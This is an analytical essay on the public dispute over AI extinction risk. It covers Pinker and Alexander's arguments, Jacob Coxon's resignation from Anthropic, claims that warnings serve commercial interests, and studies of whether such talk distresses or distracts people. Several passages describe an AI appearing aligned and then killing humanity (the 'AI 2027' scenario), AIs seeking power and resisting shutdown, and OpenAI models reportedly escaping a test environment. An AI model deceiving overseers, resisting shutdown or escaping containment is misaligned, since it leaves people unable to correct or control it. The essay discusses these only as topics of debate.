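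Alexander overstates things slightly, because someone who doubts that AI will improve exponentially may still expect it to improve. He also chose which of Pinker's predictions to cite, and many others underestimated AI too, even superforecasters in 2022. Still, the predictions all erred in the same direction, and they came from the theory that Pinker still uses to argue against superintelligence. That is a good reason to put less trust in his sense of what AI cannot do. The failed predictions are much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill people, because they weren't about that.

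Alexander has also put his name to a forecast that people can check. Pinker observes that "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the most likely year when it was published, and that 2027 was about six weeks away when he wrote. The year refers to when somebody builds AGI, though readers could easily take it as a date for the end of the world. In the passage Pinker quotes from the scenario, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

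### Does knowledge need experiments?

Pinker also argues that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment, so however intelligent a system is, it can't work out by thought alone which drugs are safe.

A drug trial takes years even if a genius designs it, and an AI that could think a thousand times faster than people would still spend much of its time waiting for results. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't answer this point, because mathematicians don't need laboratories. Nor does evidence that each model is better than the last.

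So Pinker has a good argument against the fastest scenarios, but it is weaker if the AI can take its time. An AI can learn from published experiments, and one that controlled laboratories could run its own. How much new knowledge it needs also depends on what it is trying to do. In "AI 2027" the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to hunt down the survivors. Drones already exist, but nobody has built a pathogen like that, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that it would work without testing it, so Pinker's argument applies directly to that step.

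### Would an AI want power, and could it do without people?

In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast episode with Pinker, Shermer (2026) asks whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Pinker has long said that it doesn't. His reasoning is that natural selection made people competitive, while an AI that engineers design has no such history, and that being good at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals a system has.

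Many of the people he criticises agree with him about this. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But he drew the opposite conclusion from this, that a highly intelligent AI won't automatically want what is good for people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even an AI with no desire to dominate might seek power, because having resources and not being switched off are useful for nearly any goal.

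So Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether engineers can control which goals an AI ends up with. Pinker expects them to succeed, as they do in making other products safe. According to Robbins, Alexander believes a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Evidence on this question comes from testing real systems, and general reflection on the nature of intelligence won't settle it.

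Robbins also reports that the two argued about AI's dependence on people. Pinker regards AI's need for chips and electricity that people produce as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. The scenario Pinker quotes shows how this might happen. The AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before killing everyone.

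Pinker's insurance therefore works only as long as people insist on running the power stations and chip factories themselves. They might well insist, but letting AI do it would be very profitable, and in the scenario nobody has a reason to refuse because the AI has behaved well until then. How likely people are to hand over control depends at least as much on companies and governments as on the technology.

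### "Moods with decimal points"

Pinker also objects to putting numbers on the risk of extinction at all. According to Robbins, he dismisses Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". He made the same complaint less sharply in *Enlightenment Now*, where he said such figures only reflect how confident somebody feels.

Pinker cites two figures from Alexander, one in five and one in three, neither of which has a decimal point. They come from separate blog posts, and the higher one is from a 2023 post explaining why Alexander was less of a doomer than some other people. Robbins gives his odds as 25–30%.

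The complaint still has some merit. Karger and colleagues found that changing the answer format could lower people's answers nearly a million-fold, so people can hardly have had a definite number in mind.

A defender can point to Pinker's own remark, linked to a betting market, that Alexander's odds make extinction by AI more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The 2028 nomination will happen only once, so this comparison would mean nothing if the probability of a one-off event were merely a mood. Pinker's suggestion of betting on verifiable predictions also implies that such probabilities are meaningful, because two people can't bet without agreeing on odds.

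There are also ways to tell a good probability from a mood. One is to charge forecasters a penalty equal to the square of the difference between their stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone really believes that an event has a 20% chance. If they state a probability *p*, the penalty they should expect is

0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*².

The expected penalty is smallest, at 0.16, when *p* is 0.2. Saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.20. Forecasters therefore do best by stating what they believe, and over hundreds of questions the penalties show which forecasters are worth listening to.

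If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to mark down the forecasters who got it wrong. A forecaster with a good record on elections and technology may have no special insight into extinction. Track records also haven't helped to choose between high and low estimates so far, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were. The defence shows that an estimate of "one in four" is meaningful, but not that it is right.

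Alexander could also appeal to other people's estimates. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander's own estimate is higher than 10%, but he is clearly not the only one who thinks the risk is substantial, though such widespread concern could still reflect a shared mood.

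Pinker's 2023 complaint about chains of dubious assumptions better explains where the numbers come from. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen, and someone gives each an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. Someone who gives each step 50% gets about 3%. Moderate differences at each step can therefore put two people's totals more than a factor of ten apart, even if neither person is in a bad mood.

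The example favours Pinker in one way, because people who lay out a plausible story often give each step too high a probability. But it leaves out other routes to extinction, which would raise the total. In either case, a useful argument would be about the steps.

Dropping the numbers wouldn't remove the judgement behind them. Pinker favours regulating AI and opposes banning it. That position makes sense if the chance of catastrophe is fairly low, but much less sense if it is one in three.

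### Where they agree

Robbins complains that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they disagree about. Robbins thinks both men believe that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

Pinker and Alexander's agreement about a ban may be shallow. Robbins also says that Alexander sees only two futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Presumably Alexander hopes the research will make a ban unnecessary. The two men seem to want different rules in the meantime. Alexander would limit computing power, while Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies pay for the harm they cause.

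Whether Pinker behaved dishonourably and whether Alexander is paranoid are questions about character, which they could settle without learning anything about AI. Their disagreements about AI concern how far and how fast its abilities will grow, what goals it will have, and whether people will keep control of what it runs on. The dispute over numerical estimates of the risk involves both AI and character. Pinker has a serious point about whether anyone can estimate such a risk, but by calling the estimates moods he makes it a comment on the people who produce them.

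Pinker and Alexander may disagree less about AI than they seem to. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) considers three claims popular among rationalists: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams points out that each claim combines a view about the direction of AI with a view about speed and scale.

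Pinker doubted that the next models would be much better, and he was wrong. But his argument about experiments is mostly about how fast AI will change the world. He could admit that AI will probably surpass people at most mental work and still maintain that the change will take decades, which would give engineers and governments time to correct their mistakes. Even if Alexander is right about all three claims, he still has to show that the resulting AI would kill everyone, because none of them is about extinction.

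## Do warnings of extinction serve the interests of those who give them?

Some critics say that people warn of extinction from AI because they benefit from doing so, and would do it even if the danger were imaginary. This charge questions the forecasters' sincerity, which people who only call them gloomy accept.

This charge conflicts with the charge of depression if a critic makes both against the same person. But a critic could make them against different people, by saying that calculating executives use frightened researchers. Someone might also believe in a danger and exaggerate it for gain, as a charity might exaggerate a real famine.

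There are at least four ways a warning might pay:

- It advertises the product, because an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough to do a company's accounts.
- It wins rules that established companies can meet and new competitors can't.
- It attracts money from donors who want somebody to prevent the disaster.
- It makes the person who gives it famous.

Some critics add that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does.

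### Jacob Coxon's resignation

All of these theories came up after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In seven posts on X, he wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. He said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Coxon, executives if anything toned down their fears for the press and admitted them in private.

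Coxon also explained why people who believe this carry on. He said many at OpenAI had not really taken in the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but thought they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make the company cut corners later. His main disclosure was about what his colleagues believed, and they were free to contradict him.

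Several Anthropic researchers agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". Some accounts shortened this to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, a third Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

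Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He told CBS News in an interview that week (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*) that the industry had lied about the risks for too long and that "we need to slow down". The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Coxon and Amodei disagreed about the remedy. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon contemplated a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon objected to private companies deciding to enter the endgame. In Amodei's essay, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. paddo concludes that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon. This is a better complaint than the charge that Amodei was faking, because it doesn't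 depend on knowing what he privately believes.

### Why this warning spread

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably smaller, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. By 25 September the posts had 173 million views. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar complaint about safety, drew about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

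Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

The warning was hardly new. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment. Coxon thought his posts drew attention because they came soon after several such escapes, while paddo credits the colleagues who confirmed the posts. Lichtenberg adds that the public had already turned against data centres, and describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. True and false claims can both spread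 this way, so 173 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right, and they are not evidence of a publicity campaign either.

### What critics got wrong about Coxon

Journalists were soon calling Coxon names. The Information's headline was *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, and Gizmodo's was *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. When the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", Coxon told *Time* that the word was "kind of insane", given what the companies' own chief executives say in public.

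Both Coxon's admirers and his critics made mistakes about his career. The headline on the Associated Press report in Fortune says he quit over what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he divided those years between two companies and spent nearly all of them at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-4o among other projects. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) understates his time at Anthropic, repeating a claim that he had been there for about six weeks, "or at most a few months". Coxon told Axios it was four months.

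The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, reports that Coxon joined Anthropic in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most. His own figure fits what he said about his shares, which would have started to vest after six months, two months after he left. Either way, he was new to the company and was not a safety researcher. That matters less because his claims did not depend on long experience there, and Hubinger and Marks backed them.

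Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation because he left before any of his shares vested. That is true of Anthropic, but he still holds equity in OpenAI and could profit if frightening talk makes AI companies more valuable. However, someone after money could have stayed at Anthropic for another two months.

Sceptics also found signs of planning. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. paddo explains this as an ordinary press embargo, and notes that the claims tying Coxon to money from safety fellowships are weaker. Coxon clearly wanted attention, but a person who sincerely thought everyone might die would want it too, so a well-planned announcement is weak evidence of whether he was sincere.

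Fame is a slightly better explanation, since he had a Wikipedia article within a day and told *Wired* that he might take up independent commentary. But he could not have counted on it. Judging by the attention Leike and Sharma received, he could have expected a few million views and a week of interviews for giving up a very well-paid job.

### The case that doom is good for business

Tenbarge calls apocalyptic talk "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer regulation. When she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, anxious readers asked her why any company would say it was working towards human extinction. She answers that billionaires profit from the panic while everyone else lives with AI's pollution, sexual deepfakes and disinformation.

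Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written about the AI business for the AI Now Institute, links the warnings to the end of nearly free borrowing, after which technology companies laid off many workers in 2022 and 2023. AI companies had raised a great deal of money and urgently needed something to sell, he argues, so they told a story about a technology that would soon have a life of its own, and that businesses could simply ask how to make more money. On this account, the threat and the sales pitch depend on the same claim about how powerful AI is.

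Amodei tends to present AI's benefits and risks together. *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the opening of his September essay, which says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and only then turns to the risks. The timing also looks suspicious, because Anthropic's leaders gave some of their gravest warnings two months before they hoped to sell shares to the public. Two days after Coxon resigned, Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares. *The making of Anthropic* says that Anthropic planned to list on Nasdaq in mid-November.

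The science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, and it doesn't depend on anybody lying. He argues that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on the rest of us, drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things that nobody else can understand, and Ball thinks they now believe it themselves. The myth implies that AI must be especially dangerous because it comes from their special genius.

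Ball is most persuasive about journalists. He describes Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Interviewers assume that the people who make a technology know best what it will do to the world. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about how the news constructs expertise. Someone can be very good at pretraining and have no special ability to forecast extinction, so an interviewer should ask where the 10% comes from.

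He is less persuasive about where the story came from. He lists earlier warnings by Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, none of whom spoke for an AI company. Bostrom published his paper on existential risks in 2002, before the industry existed. The companies didn't invent the story, though they may well have spread it further than philosophers could.

### Alexander's reply

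Scott Alexander, replying in October to the theories about hype, distraction and regulation, called them all "clearly false". He gave three reasons.

He first argues that experts who don't work for the big companies are just as worried. His main evidence is the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which most of the researchers were academics and over half put the risk at 10% or more. He also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and notes that Yann LeCun, the third "godfather" of modern AI, is unworried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Others gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024.

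Alexander slightly overstates his case. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, though he has just mentioned that Hinton left Google to speak. The survey result he quotes also shows only that academics are worried. Showing that they are as worried as company staff would take a comparison of the two groups. But the result is still a serious problem for the idea that the fear is an advertising campaign, because most academics have no shares to promote. Ball could answer that the industry's story has influenced academics too. That's possible, but they publish research on AI and are better placed than most to see through a sales pitch.

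His second reason is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and worried that competing companies would neglect it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he co-founded OpenAI that December, so a sceptic might say he was already preparing for its launch.

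Amodei's record is good evidence that he didn't make up his fears to sell shares. But a sincere belief can become convenient later. Someone who has worried about AI since 2013 may voice that worry more often when doing so brings in customers, or may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Investors can also make warnings coincide with commercial success without anyone exaggerating. If they prefer founders who think AI will be enormously powerful, those founders will end up running the largest companies, and many of them will be frightened as well as excited.

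To tell whether Amodei's warnings merely suit his interests, we would have to look at what he said when those interests pointed the other way. Some evidence of this kind exists, and it mostly favours him. *The New Yorker* reports that in 2017 he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI avoid an arms race by forming a coalition with other AI developers. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. At least in that meeting, safety looked like an obstacle to making money. In November 2024, when Amodei already had a product to sell, Fortune (2024) reported him saying that the models of the day were "not smart enough" or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk. That would be a strange thing to say if he were using danger to advertise his product.

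Alexander's third reason is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Telling the public that a product may kill them does seem a reckless way to raise the share price. Sanders argued for a pause on the grounds that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger, which is exactly the response a company should fear. A business that wanted only to look powerful could talk about curing cancer, which wouldn't give a senator reasons to shut it down.

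This makes a deliberate plot unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the milder theory that companies benefit from fears they sincerely hold. Buyers and investors may well hear "dangerous" as "powerful" even if nobody intends them to. The theory also explained more in 2023, when customers had to take a lot on trust, than it does in 2026, when a company can give an AI agent a day's work and see whether it finishes.

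### Would safety rules shut out competitors?

Alexander considers this the most popular of the theories, and it has supporters on both the right and the left. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson explains that a company that can't repeal a law may instead gain control of the officials who enforce it, which political scientists call regulatory capture. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new airline for the main routes.

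LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, quotes another conservative, who thinks the "AI hysteria" is meant to bring censorship and control, and to "keep anybody else out for decades to come". Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also worries about regulatory capture. He calls Donald Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

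Noah's position seems the most sensible of these, because regulatory capture is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules and has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Airline passengers needed protection from crashes even while the board was protecting airlines from competition. Amodei could be sincere and still favour rules that suit Anthropic, since people often believe that what is good for them is good for everyone.

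The details of a proposed law are therefore better evidence of regulatory capture than the motives of its supporters. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that weakened a California safety bill, then gave it qualified support, but the governor vetoed it. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened Anthropic and its largest rivals while leaving most start-ups alone. A law designed for capture would normally burden start-ups and spare large companies. But critics said the bill would discourage companies from publishing powerful models for anyone to use, which was how Meta competed, so some incumbents might have gained from it.

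Matthew Petti's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026) makes a similar point without accusing anyone of bad faith. It argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Byrne, a lawyer who sees no evidence that AI will kill everyone, says one could just as easily argue that the government should force Anthropic to publish its models. Publishing them would prevent a monopoly, but if the models are dangerous it would also put them beyond anyone's control, so whether to do it still depends on how large the risk is.

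### Donors

Nonprofits depend on donors rather than a share price, and a group that tells its supporters the danger has shrunk may have to lay off staff. Charities that work on cancer or malaria have the same incentive, and people don't usually conclude from this that those diseases are exaggerated. The incentive is a reason to check a charity's figures, particularly when donors can't easily see whether the problem is getting smaller.

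In AI safety, the donors' interests are also mixed. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune has paid for much of the field's research, was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics outside the field suspect that such funding encourages researchers to raise alarm. Some people in the field suspect instead that funders with ties to Anthropic are reluctant to support anyone who wants to stop the company.

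*What just happened?* makes the related complaint that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety". On this view, the companies gained more from recruitment and technical progress than from frightening the public. People who cared about safety went to work for them, and much of what those people learned also made the models more useful. This may be the most damaging version of the charge, and it depends on the researchers' sincerity.

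### The accusers' interests

Many of the people who accuse others of profiting from doom have money in AI themselves. Marc Andreessen, who has called people who warn about AI risk "a cult", runs a venture capital firm that has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, including OpenAI. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says and objected to leaving AI development to a few companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who develops AI, so it benefits when more companies develop it. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie". According to Fortune (2025), he said he felt obliged to warn people "because we can have such a good world if we get everything right".

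After Coxon's resignation, Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was promoting the backlash. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a doomer cult or linked AI safety to the "woke left". All nine lines of attack became more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

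Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm, or to political groups that oppose regulating AI, such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. The White House shared a Pentagon account's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", around the time Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX". Johnston concludes that the accusers are as open to the charge of running a paid influence campaign as the people they accuse.

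His evidence shows that people with an interest in the outcome were vocal, but not that they were coordinated. Criticism would also have risen suddenly after a post with 173 million views if the critics were acting independently. He chose the accounts by searching for particular arguments, so his sample can't show what share of the criticism came from the industry. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who think safety fears are industry hype. He concedes that many groups warning about AI are well funded.

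Johnston also takes a side in this debate, as the founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. It isn't clear who funds Model Republic, the newsletter that published his report. Readers who want critics of AI safety to disclose their backers should want Model Republic to do so too.

Some of the political spending is public. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. This spending is hard to reconcile with a single industry plot to win regulation by frightening people, because Brockman was funding opposition to the sort of rules that OpenAI supposedly wanted.

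If a financial interest disqualifies a speaker, it disqualifies Amodei, Andreessen, Huang and LeCun. The people left are mostly academics and others with little money at stake. They disagree about how large the risk is, but few of the AI researchers among them put it at zero.

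## Does talk of extinction harm listeners or crowd out other problems?

Critics say that talk of extinction frightens people, draws attention away from the damage AI already does, and encourages violence. All of this could be true even if the danger is real and the people warning about it are sincere and don't profit from it.

### Distress

In his 2018 op-ed about false alarms, Pinker complained that few writers on technological risk think about the "cumulative psychological effects of the drumbeat of doom". He quoted the environmental communicator Elin Kelsey, who says a quarter of Australian children are so troubled that they expect the world to end before they get older. Kelsey finds it odd that film ratings protect children from sex and violence while schools invite scientists to tell second-graders that the planet is ruined. Pinker added that about 15% of people worldwide, and between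 a quarter and a third of Americans, expect the world to end in their lifetimes.

These figures show that many people expect the end of the world, but not why. They all date from before most people had heard that AI might cause it. Some respondents presumably had religious reasons, and those who expect the Second Coming may even look forward to it.

Pinker worried most about resignation. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, which asked whether the future looked so grim that people had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed. But the survey, by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, also found that almost 80% of all respondents wanted people to transform their way of life to create a better future. About half of all respondents agreed with the grim statement, so at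 least roughly three in ten must have agreed with both, and putting family first doesn't necessarily mean giving up on everyone else.

Torres replies in *A Detailed Critique of One Section* that some writers have thought hard about these effects. Torres's own book stresses how much good the future could hold, and quotes the novelist Cormac McCarthy's remark that being a pessimist is no reason to be gloomy. This answers Pinker's complaint about writers, but it isn't evidence of how readers felt.

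Freitas-Groff shared some of Pinker's concern, but thought AI safety researchers were already careful. When Freitas-Groff suggested in 2017 that they make more people aware of the risk, many objected that hyperbole could do serious damage. That defence was fair in 2018, but it is less convincing now that two of the field's best-known people have published a bestseller called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

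Journalists have the impression that readers are frightened. Writing in Fortune two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026) called Coxon's thread another doomsday post that leaves the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Kat Tenbarge heard from anxious readers the same week. But people who write to a journalist about AI are probably more worried than those who don't, and Forlini was describing how things felt to a reporter who covers AI every day.

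Research on climate change gives a better idea of how common such distress could become. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey can't separate the effect of warnings from that of floods and fires, though. Its findings also may not carry over to AI, since most people have never seen an AI do anything that looks like the start of an extinction.

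To find out what effect the warnings have, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read them or not, then measure anxiety and sleep some weeks later. Comparing people who already read the warnings with people who don't wouldn't work, because anxious people may be more likely to seek them out.

Forlini's other complaint, that Coxon didn't tell people what to do, has more research behind it. A 2015 review of frightening messages by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with about 27,000 people. On average, the messages modestly shifted people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and they worked better when they also said what people could do. The review found no circumstances in which they backfired, but it didn't measure distress. Many of the messages were about health, where a person can get a vaccine or stop smoking. An ordinary reader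 can do little about superintelligence beyond writing to a politician or joining a campaign.

Pinker concedes that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real". That goes a little too far, because people's feelings should still affect how someone warns them. Doctors tell patients they have cancer even though the news is upsetting, but they try not to exaggerate, and they explain the treatment. Extinction warnings very probably distress some people, but it is much less clear how many or how badly, and Pinker's figures don't help settle that.

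### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar complaint in *Scientific American*. The present harms that worry such critics include biased decisions, deepfake pornography, misinformation and lost jobs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the milder view of the House of Lords, which thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and mustn't distract policymakers, but didn't rule out a catastrophe.

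Pinker had made a more general version of the argument in 2018. He wrote that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety" and that adding exotic scenarios to the list of dangers makes climate change and nuclear war seem less urgent. Freitas-Groff answers that this begs the question, because whether AI deserves any of the budget depends on whether it is a serious risk. *Big bang, low bar* answers *Nature* with the reasoning behind fire insurance, that a bad enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

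Those replies are right about how people ought to divide their attention. But the critics also make a factual claim, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about other things, and whether that is true doesn't depend on the size of the risk.

Gary Marcus returned to the complaint after seeing Coxon tell the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) says that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse. Marcus defends Coxon against false stories about his career and thinks the thread revealed a lot about how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. But like Philip Ball, he doubts that people who build AI are experts on how humanity might end.

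Marcus says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligence that wanted to kill everybody would do it. The best attempt he knows is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and he calls that part weak. He also says that doomers are "fabulous" at getting publicity and have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. According to him, none of the safety work they have funded has produced a proven solution.

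Most of this is about whether the forecast is right and whether the money was well spent. Marcus says the warnings made things worse mainly by making AI companies richer and more powerful, which is a different harm from distraction. His examples of doomer publicity include the 2023 petition for a pause, which he signed. He evidently thought then that a campaign could draw attention to several kinds of risk at once.

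Much of the money for existential-risk research came from donors in effective altruism, who might otherwise have spent it on malaria or pandemics rather than on addressing present harms from AI, such as biased software.

#### The headline experiments

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the factual claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part in more than one.

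Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

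Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
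|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
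| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate risks went up with extinction headlines, though mostly by amounts that could easily be chance. The ratings should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those risks. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

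The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A critic could fairly cite this drop, but the third experiment used the same question with more participants and found a small rise. The average of the two results, weighted by number of participants, is a drop of about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

Supporters of existential-risk work have emphasized this study. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". It adds that Hoes was hardly biased towards people who fear AI doom, since she referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result. That is a good reason to trust the result, but the paper's conclusion is too broad. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't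 "automatically" draw attention away from present ones.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to decide what goes in it.

#### Governments and newspapers

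The stronger form of the complaint is therefore about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple theory that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

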